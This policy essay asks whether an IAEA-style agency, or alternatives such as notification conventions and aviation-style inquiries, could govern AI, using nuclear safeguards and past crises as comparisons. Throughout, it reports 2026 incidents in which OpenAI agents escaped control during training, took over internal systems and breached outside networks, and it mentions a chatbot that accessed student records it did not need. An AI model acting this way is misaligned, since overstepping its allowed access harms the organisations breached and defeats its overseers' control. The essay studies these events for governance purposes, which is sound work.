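The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia led fairly directly to a modest new institution. In May 2008, seven NATO members signed an agreement to set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Estonia had first suggested the centre in 2004, and NATO had approved the concept before the attacks began. The centre does research, runs exercises and trains officials. It does not investigate attacks or defend anyone's networks, so an ally that comes under attack still turns to NATO itself.

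### What separated the quick results from the slow ones

The table adds the financial crisis of 2008, after which governments turned an existing forum of financial officials into the stronger Financial Stability Board.

| Crisis | Result | Time from crisis to text | Did a body already exist? | Did the leading powers agree? | Powers that resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | IAEA statute, 1956 | 11 years | Only a negotiating commission, from 1946 | From 1955 | Inspections where states accept them |
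| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Guidelines | About 5 years | IAEA | Not to a treaty | None |
| Iraqi chemical attacks, from 1983 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | About 9 years | Only negotiations | From 1990 | Permanent inspectorate |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two conventions | 5 months | IAEA | Yes | Duty to notify, voluntary help |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | No agreement | – | BWC, without an agency | No, the US refused | None |
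| SARS, 2003 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | About 2 years | WHO | Yes | Wider duty to notify, use of unofficial reports |
| Estonia, 2007 | Tallinn centre, 2008 | 1 year | NATO | Yes, within NATO | Research and training |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board, 2009 | 7 months | A weaker forum | Yes | Monitoring and recommendations |
| COVID-19, 2019 | Amended regulations, 2024; Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | More than 4 and 5 years | WHO | No, the US rejected the amendments | A higher level of alarm, no enforcement |

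Every text that governments finished within about two years came through an existing body, and none gave that body a right to enter a country without its consent. The two new inspectorates took roughly a decade each. Both depended on improved relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, one after Stalin's death and the other at the end of the Cold War. Two cases cannot prove that a new inspectorate always needs such an improvement, but in none of the cases here did governments create one while a leading power objected.

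An existing body was not enough by itself. The IAEA existed in 1979 and WHO in 2019, yet governments still did little or took years to act. Both conditions look unfavourable for AI in late 2026, since no body is responsible for loss of control and the United States opposes a global regulator. The main exception is the US–China incident channel, which the two governments have at least agreed to set up.

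### Could an AI crisis open the way?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, contains the fullest argument that a crisis could make a binding international agreement on AI possible. The paper was written for Chatham House, a London policy institute, and published in March 2026, before the agent incidents became public. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak institutions and the power of private companies make such agreements close to impossible in normal times. In their view, a crisis could create a "narrow opening" by making inaction more damaging and weakening the governments that would otherwise block a deal, but the opening would close as attention moved on.

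Wilkinson and colleagues compare the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry attack and COVID-19. WannaCry was malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. The attack changed how Britain organised its cyber defence but led to little change internationally, which they attribute to no institution having jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. They conclude that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. Their paper is therefore a better argument for expanding an existing body's role than for expecting a crisis to produce an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

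They argue that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, its field has respected experts, and a coordination mechanism already exists. The incidents of 2026 only partly meet these conditions. The cause became clear once OpenAI explained it, and there were experts to consult. But the known victims were mainly in the United States and Australia, with none publicly known in China, and no coordination mechanism was ready.

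Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly when the politics change. They cite a 2016 agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases, which began as an American-led draft written years earlier. The guidelines that preceded the Chernobyl treaties also support this advice. The BWC protocol is a counterexample, because its nearly finished text was of no use while the United States opposed it. A draft saves time once the leading powers have decided to agree, but it does much less to persuade them.

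The main counter-argument is that crises strengthen national control. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that wars and depressions expanded the American federal government, which never fully returned to its earlier size. In an emergency, officials use the powers they already have, which are mostly national. Congress responded to the atomic bomb with secrecy and to the anthrax letters with domestic laws. During COVID-19, governments closed borders and competed for vaccines.

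A serious loss of control could have the same effect on AI. A frightened government might take over its leading laboratories or classify their work, which would make it harder for inspectors to get in than it is today. National control could delay an international agreement through the period when people most wanted one, but it does not rule out a later one. The McMahon Act gave way to Atoms for Peace within about eight years.

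### The crises that left no agency behind

All of these comparisons suffer from selection bias. Histories of international organisations start from organisations that exist and work backwards to the disaster that seems to explain them, so crises that produced no agency are easy to miss.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat until its last days, and members of the BWC agreed only to exchange annual declarations. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant belonged to the subsidiary of an American company, and no international body was responsible for chemical plant safety. Bhopal led to new national laws and, nine years later, to a labour convention that few countries have ratified,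 but it did not lead to an international agency.

Other agencies formed without a disaster. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because they needed common rules for sending messages across borders. The union is now the UN agency for telecommunications.

Long delays make it even harder to tell whether a crisis led to an agency. Eleven years passed between Hiroshima and the IAEA's statute, and in that time the Soviet leadership changed, the hydrogen bomb was developed and a commercial race to sell reactors began. Crediting the IAEA to Hiroshima is about as justified as it would be to credit an AI agency founded in 2037 to the Hugging Face breach.

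## How far the IAEA's methods would work for AI

Governments that wanted an IAEA for AI would first have to decide what its inspectors should count. The IAEA counts nuclear material, which is heavy, radioactive and very hard to make. AI developers use chips, electricity and files, and only the chips are much like uranium. The files are probably the most dangerous part, and anyone who has them can copy them.

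### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires all but five of its members to renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. The standard safeguards agreement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities.

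The state does the bookkeeping and the IAEA audits it. The state sends the agency an initial inventory and a description of each plant, then reports what comes in and goes out, normally within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors compare these records with what they can count, weigh and sample. A plant that began the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 200 and shipped 150 should have 550 left. If the inspectors measure 548, two kilograms are "unaccounted for". The uranium might be stuck in the pipes, the scales might be slightly off, or someone might have taken it.

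Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and monitors for movement, radiation and power, according to an IAEA document. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to count the material again. They aim to detect in time whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. Bunn, in *International Safeguards*, puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

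The agreement also limits how much inspection a state must accept. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E person-days or 450 person-days, whichever is greater. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, that is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent is 1.6 effective kilograms, while 100 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent is 81. The unit roughly measures how close the material is to a weapon, and nobody has a good equivalent for AI.

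IAEA inspectors usually give between a day and a week's notice of a routine visit, and can make some visits unannounced. But they can go only to agreed points in the plant, and normally need the state's agreement to go anywhere else. The state can also reject individual inspectors.

These limits mattered in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme while it had a safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that it also had to look for material and activities that states had not declared. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. States that accept the protocol must also declare nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples to look for traces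 of undeclared work. A state can ask inspectors to protect commercial secrets, but it cannot use this to stop them doing their job.

The protocol is voluntary. A proposed US-Saudi nuclear deal, for example, allows inspections at two hours' notice but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

Inspectors report any violation to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. Under the statute (in the same James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection), the board tells the state to fix the problem and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The board can also refer a case to the Security Council if it cannot verify that no nuclear material is missing. The board decides by majority, so the accused state can't block a referral,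 whereas it could block a finding under the BWC. The agency can withdraw its help and suspend a member's privileges. Sanctions are up to the Security Council, where any permanent member has a veto.

The United States and China are two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets keep nuclear weapons, so they choose which of their plants and activities the IAEA may inspect. An AI agency on the same terms would have full inspection rights in most countries, but not in the two with most of the leading AI developers. *Who watches the watchers*, a July 2026 analysis of 128 arms-control agreements, warns of this kind of imbalance, having found that monitoring powers and compliance burdens tend to grow together while the power to contest decisions lags behind.

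### The IAEA's other job

The IAEA also deals with accidents. Its statute lists safety standards separately from safeguards, and the conventions adopted after Chernobyl require it to pass on warnings and requests for help. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, which helps countries share information quickly in a nuclear crisis.

The IAEA's safeguards are designed for a state that may be lying, while its accident system is designed for one that has had a disaster and, though perhaps embarrassed, mostly wants it to end. A loss of control over AI usually looks more like an accident. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI did not hide its agents from inspectors, because for some time it did not know what they were doing.

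Most proposals for AI copy the IAEA's safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as the best precedents for a binding regime with technical inspections. This approach makes sense if the aim is to stop a government from secretly training a forbidden model, but it is an indirect way to make sure that a hospital, for example, is warned about an escaped AI agent.

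One part of the safeguards agreement does suit loss of control. A state must send the IAEA a special report "without delay" if containment has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could remove nuclear material without authorisation, even if none is missing yet. An equivalent rule for AI would have required a report on 5 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal system. That was six days before the agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems.

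### Krawec's study of 24 tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, covering both model development and computing hardware. Krawec assesses how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI.

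The IAEA draws on what states report, what inspectors collect, and other sources such as news and satellite images. According to Krawec, the system works because analysts check these sources against each other. Many of the IAEA's tools, such as swab tests, detect or measure nuclear material and so have no direct use for AI. The tools for handling documents and declarations carry over best.

Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates the feasibility of each:

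| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports, such as extra trade data | Developers publish incidents, test results and outside audits | Medium |
| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

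The ratings measure how easily someone could introduce each tool, not how much it would reveal. The database scores high because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec considers the hardware list a sound idea, but it scores low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The study suggests that the main obstacle to counting chips is political, and the low score is not an argument against creating such a body.

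Public information was useful in 2026. Rowan H-J, the outside researcher who published the UNCTAD case, used wiki logs and a shared dataset to link the activity to OpenAI's agents. But that was three months after the activity stopped, and nobody outside OpenAI could have found the late-May warning signs in a database of press releases and patents.

### What inspectors would count

The table compares enriched uranium with five things that an AI agency might try to monitor.

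| Object | Can outsiders detect it? | Can people copy it? | Harmless uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Yes, from radiation and traces | No | Power and research, mostly at low enrichment |
| Advanced chips | Yes, on site | No, and few companies can make them | Nearly all computing that needs speed |
| Large data centres | Yes, from their size, heat and power use | Only by building another | Nearly everything online |
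| Training runs | Only with access to records or hardware | Yes, with enough chips and the method | Most of them |
| Model weights | Hardly at all | Yes, like any file | Most uses of the model |
| Deployed agents | From what they do, often without knowing whose they are | Yes, if someone has the weights and a computer | Most tasks |

Chips are the most promising thing to monitor. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks they may be easier to monitor than nuclear material. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that there is only one TSMC and one ASML, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them.

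*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares several ways of checking where chips are and what they do. Visits to data centres are an established method but are invasive. Video inspections are invasive mainly during setup. Checking whether a buyer's declared use fits its business isn't invasive. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer is a newer idea. It is probably necessary, because a developer can use chips without owning them.

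Large data centres are also hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised data centres and training runs. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, but that visits take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch a developer that is deceiving the auditors, is not yet feasible.

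Knowing that a building contains 100,000 chips does not reveal what they are used for. A uranium plant's enrichment level is strong evidence of its purpose, but people can use the same chips to design a vaccine and train a hacking agent on the same day. Many proposals therefore set a compute threshold, a total number of calculations above which a training run requires scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that the agency would have to verify all computing power above the threshold and specify which chips to track. The paper covers only specialised AI chips, so it does not settle whether people could also use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

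A computing-power threshold would need frequent revision. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium can stay at 8 kilograms for decades because the amount in a bomb depends on physics, but the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. A threshold that covered every dangerous model this year might miss some next year. If governments lowered it enough to be safe, the agency would have many more harmless projects to inspect.

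Even an inspector with full access would have trouble judging the model itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no equivalent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international agreement to limit AI development, concedes in its *Summary* (2026) that capabilities are outpacing the tests for them. It suggests supplementing tests with whistleblower programmes and safety cases, in which a developer must argue from evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

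### When the model is a file

The biggest obstacle to nuclear-style accounting for AI is that model weights can be copied. If a thief takes ten kilograms of plutonium from a plant, the shortfall eventually shows up in the plant's books. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals with the developer, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

An agency could still guard the weights of a secret model by limiting who can access them and monitoring what leaves the data centre. Brundage imagines inspectors checking that nobody carries weights out on a thumb drive. This is closer to preventing leaks than to accounting. A single failure may be permanent because nobody could confirm that they had found every copy of a file, whereas police can sometimes recover stolen uranium and weigh it to see whether any is still missing.

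Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding them no longer restricts who can use the model. Hugging Face ran a downloadable model on its own machines to analyse the July breach, and an attacker could have run one the same way to cause a breach. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agency that watched only the largest data centres would miss most of the places where people could run a published model. The number of these places grows as models that fit on modest hardware become more capable.

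Inspections would be useful mainly before a model's release. The agency could require tests of a large model while it was in only a few known data centres, and could advise against publishing it. It could do little about a model already on thousands of computers. Notifying victims and defending networks would then matter more, and neither requires a right to inspect laboratories.

The agents of 2026 mostly did not pose this kind of problem. They ran on the computers of OpenAI, a well-known American company, which could shut them down. An inspector would have learned nothing useful about them by counting OpenAI's chips. The useful evidence was the record of what the agents were doing in training and tests, and an agency would need access to it.

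### Iran, Syria and Russia

Wasil uses Iran's nuclear programme to illustrate that an agency can detect a violation and still be unable to stop it. After dissidents revealed secret Iranian nuclear work in the early 2000s, the IAEA inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations led to a deal under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018, which weakened it considerably. The inspectors had not failed, but the deal depended on continued support from governments.

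In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, yet this had not prevented a war. He also described a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not establish whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. An AI agency might similarly track the ten largest data centres and still not know that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research.

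Wasil's other two cases involve chemical weapons, which fall under the OPCW rather than the IAEA. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's privileges after finding that it had violated the convention, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons on Ukrainian soldiers and imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that the OPCW did not officially investigate. An AI agency that accused an American or Chinese developer would face the same difficulty, since both governments can veto Security Council measures.

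These cases mainly involve governments that broke the rules deliberately and wanted to continue. They are less relevant to an accident, where the state and the developer usually want the agent stopped too. Brundage similarly argues that hardly anyone wants AI to go rogue, so competing countries may still be able to agree on minimum safety standards. Enforcement would become a problem if a government preferred to hide an accident or refused to restrict a profitable model that kept causing accidents.

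Detection also has value without enforcement. In the Iranian case, it gave other governments facts to use in negotiations. The deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from being able to produce a bomb, which left time to respond if it broke the rules. Wasil argues that AI agreements should likewise aim to allow time for research on how to control advanced systems, and need not be permanent. The methods do not have to be perfect either. A summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, because one method can cover the holes in another.

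Iran has since provided more evidence for both sides. It kept IAEA inspectors out of its enrichment sites after the 2025 war, so the agency could no longer verify a uranium stockpile that might be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*. But when the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to end their 2026 war, they chose the IAEA to supervise the nuclear part. They needed someone to count the uranium and were unlikely to trust each other's figures.

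Dangerous changes may happen much faster in AI than in nuclear programmes. Brundage thinks that some could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though others may take months. Quarterly inspections would help with the slower changes but would be almost useless for the fast ones. He suggests that AI auditors might eventually monitor continuously, but doubts that anyone knows yet which risks this would work for.

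### Kozyulin's doubts and the case for an agency

On 5 October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He said that calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable, but he considered verifying a ban "practically impossible" technically. Advanced projects may be secret, and the technology has huge numbers of users, spreads quickly, can be built into many other systems and often has both civilian and military uses. Kozyulin added that the Pentagon's position would be an important factor, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

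Kozyulin is largely right about models that are already in wide use. His argument is weaker against an agency that would watch only the largest training projects, because these need scarce chips, enormous amounts of electricity and billions of dollars. Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, which is why the IAEA has inspectors. Secrecy is a better objection, especially for military projects. The nuclear agreements let states withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, and governments would almost certainly want a similar exemption for AI.

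Belfield (2025) offers one of the fullest defences of an IAEA-style agency for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He responds to three common criticisms: that countries do not agree on how dangerous AI is, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. He expects international summits and scientific reports to help countries agree on the danger. He says most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations.

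The criticism about software is the hardest to answer. Defenders can reasonably point to the chips, as Brundage does, but that reply holds only while dangerous models need many of them. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues more broadly that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

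The case is strongest for a small agency that monitors a few very large developers and can inspect their records as well as their hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says a proposal for such an agency has to specify what the agency would certify, what would trigger closer scrutiny, and how its response would escalate. It also warns that AI moves much faster than diplomacy and that the industry might capture its regulator. The proposals leaders made in autumn 2026 addressed almost none of these points.

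### Four other designs

An IAEA-style agency is only one option. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals combine functions from different institutions, and that AI governance may end up divided among overlapping bodies. At least four simpler designs are worth comparing for loss of control.

An accident-notification convention for AI would work like the post-Chernobyl treaty on radiation. A government that learned that an AI agent had entered, or could soon enter, systems in another country would have to warn that country. The government would also need a domestic law requiring developers to report such cases to it quickly. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, proposes a legal deadline for these reports, along with registration of the most advanced models and independent audits that also cover testing environments.

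August, an AI auditor, found earlier in 2026 that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records it didn't need. The engineers fixed the problem and kept no official record, because no rule required one. A convention that covered only confirmed harm would miss cases like this, but reporting every chatbot fault would give foreign ministries more reports than they could handle. The obvious compromise is to report near misses only if they involve an agent escaping its limits or a danger to systems abroad.

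Aviation offers a model for investigations. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the country where an accident happens normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part. Investigators try to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts. They should send a preliminary report to ICAO and the other countries involved within 30 days. If similar rules had applied to AI, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare breach, the United States would have taken part, and the inquiry would have had a claim to OpenAI's records.

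Air crash investigations still depend on the country that leads them. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran led the investigation because the crash was on its territory. The flight recorders didn't reach a laboratory that could read them, in France, until July. AI agents also have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder, so governments would have to require developers to keep detailed logs before investigators could use them.

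Belfield discusses another way to borrow from aviation, a proposed International AI Organisation modelled partly on ICAO and the shipping regulator. It would check whether each country regulates its own developers properly, and foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories. The United States might find this a little easier to accept, but it would still be a form of the global governance that the country rejects.

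National AI institutes could test models jointly and compare results. They already have the staff and have worked together since 2024, so they could expand this work quickly. But testing finished models would not have helped with agents that escaped during training. For that, the institutes would have to examine how developers isolate and monitor their own experiments, which most developers would consider much more intrusive.

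Finally, governments could widen the mandate of existing cyber bodies so that national response teams and the UN contact directory accept reports about AI agents whether or not anyone meant harm. A small office could match the reports and pass on warnings. The office could probably start within months, because it would need neither a treaty nor a new definition of an armed attack. It would learn only what companies and governments chose to report.

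### Which design would have helped in 2026?

The table generously assumes that each arrangement had been in place by April 2026 and that the United States had taken part.

| Design | Hugging Face | UNCTAD | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency that counts chips | No | No | No |
| Agency that can read test records | Possibly, from late May | Possibly | Possibly |
| Accident-notification convention | Only if it covered near misses | Only if it protected international organisations | Yes, up to four weeks' earlier notice |
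| Aviation-style investigation | Better evidence afterwards | Better evidence afterwards | A right to take part and see records |
| Joint evaluation by institutes | Only if it covered internal tests | Only if it covered internal tests | Only if it covered internal tests |
| Wider mandate for cyber bodies | Possibly a faster match with OpenAI | Possibly a warning to similar sites | About nine days saved within the government |

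None of the designs would have been certain to prevent a breach. An agency with access to OpenAI's test records would have had the best chance, because it could have seen the warning signs of late May. But OpenAI's staff had the same records and let the tests continue. Inspectors would have needed the expertise to see the danger and the authority to interrupt the work, but IAEA inspectors cannot order a plant's staff to carry out any operation.

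The notification convention would have helped Australia the most, because a short deadline would have removed nearly all of the four weeks OpenAI waited before reporting the Medicare intrusion. It would have done less for Hugging Face, because an American company's agents had attacked another American company and the attack crossed no border. A domestic reporting law would have covered that case.

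A cyber clearing house might have helped earlier if UNCTAD had noticed thousands of odd requests in April and reported them. Other statistics sites could then have checked their defences before 19 June, when an agent got into the Australian portal. But UNCTAD's staff might not have thought the requests unusual, because public websites get a lot of automated traffic.

Notification and a wider cyber mandate are also the easiest to obtain, since a government can report an accident without letting foreigners into its laboratories. These measures would do very little about a state secretly training a dangerous model. Governments worried mainly about secret training would still need inspectors, and would have to persuade the United States and China to admit them.
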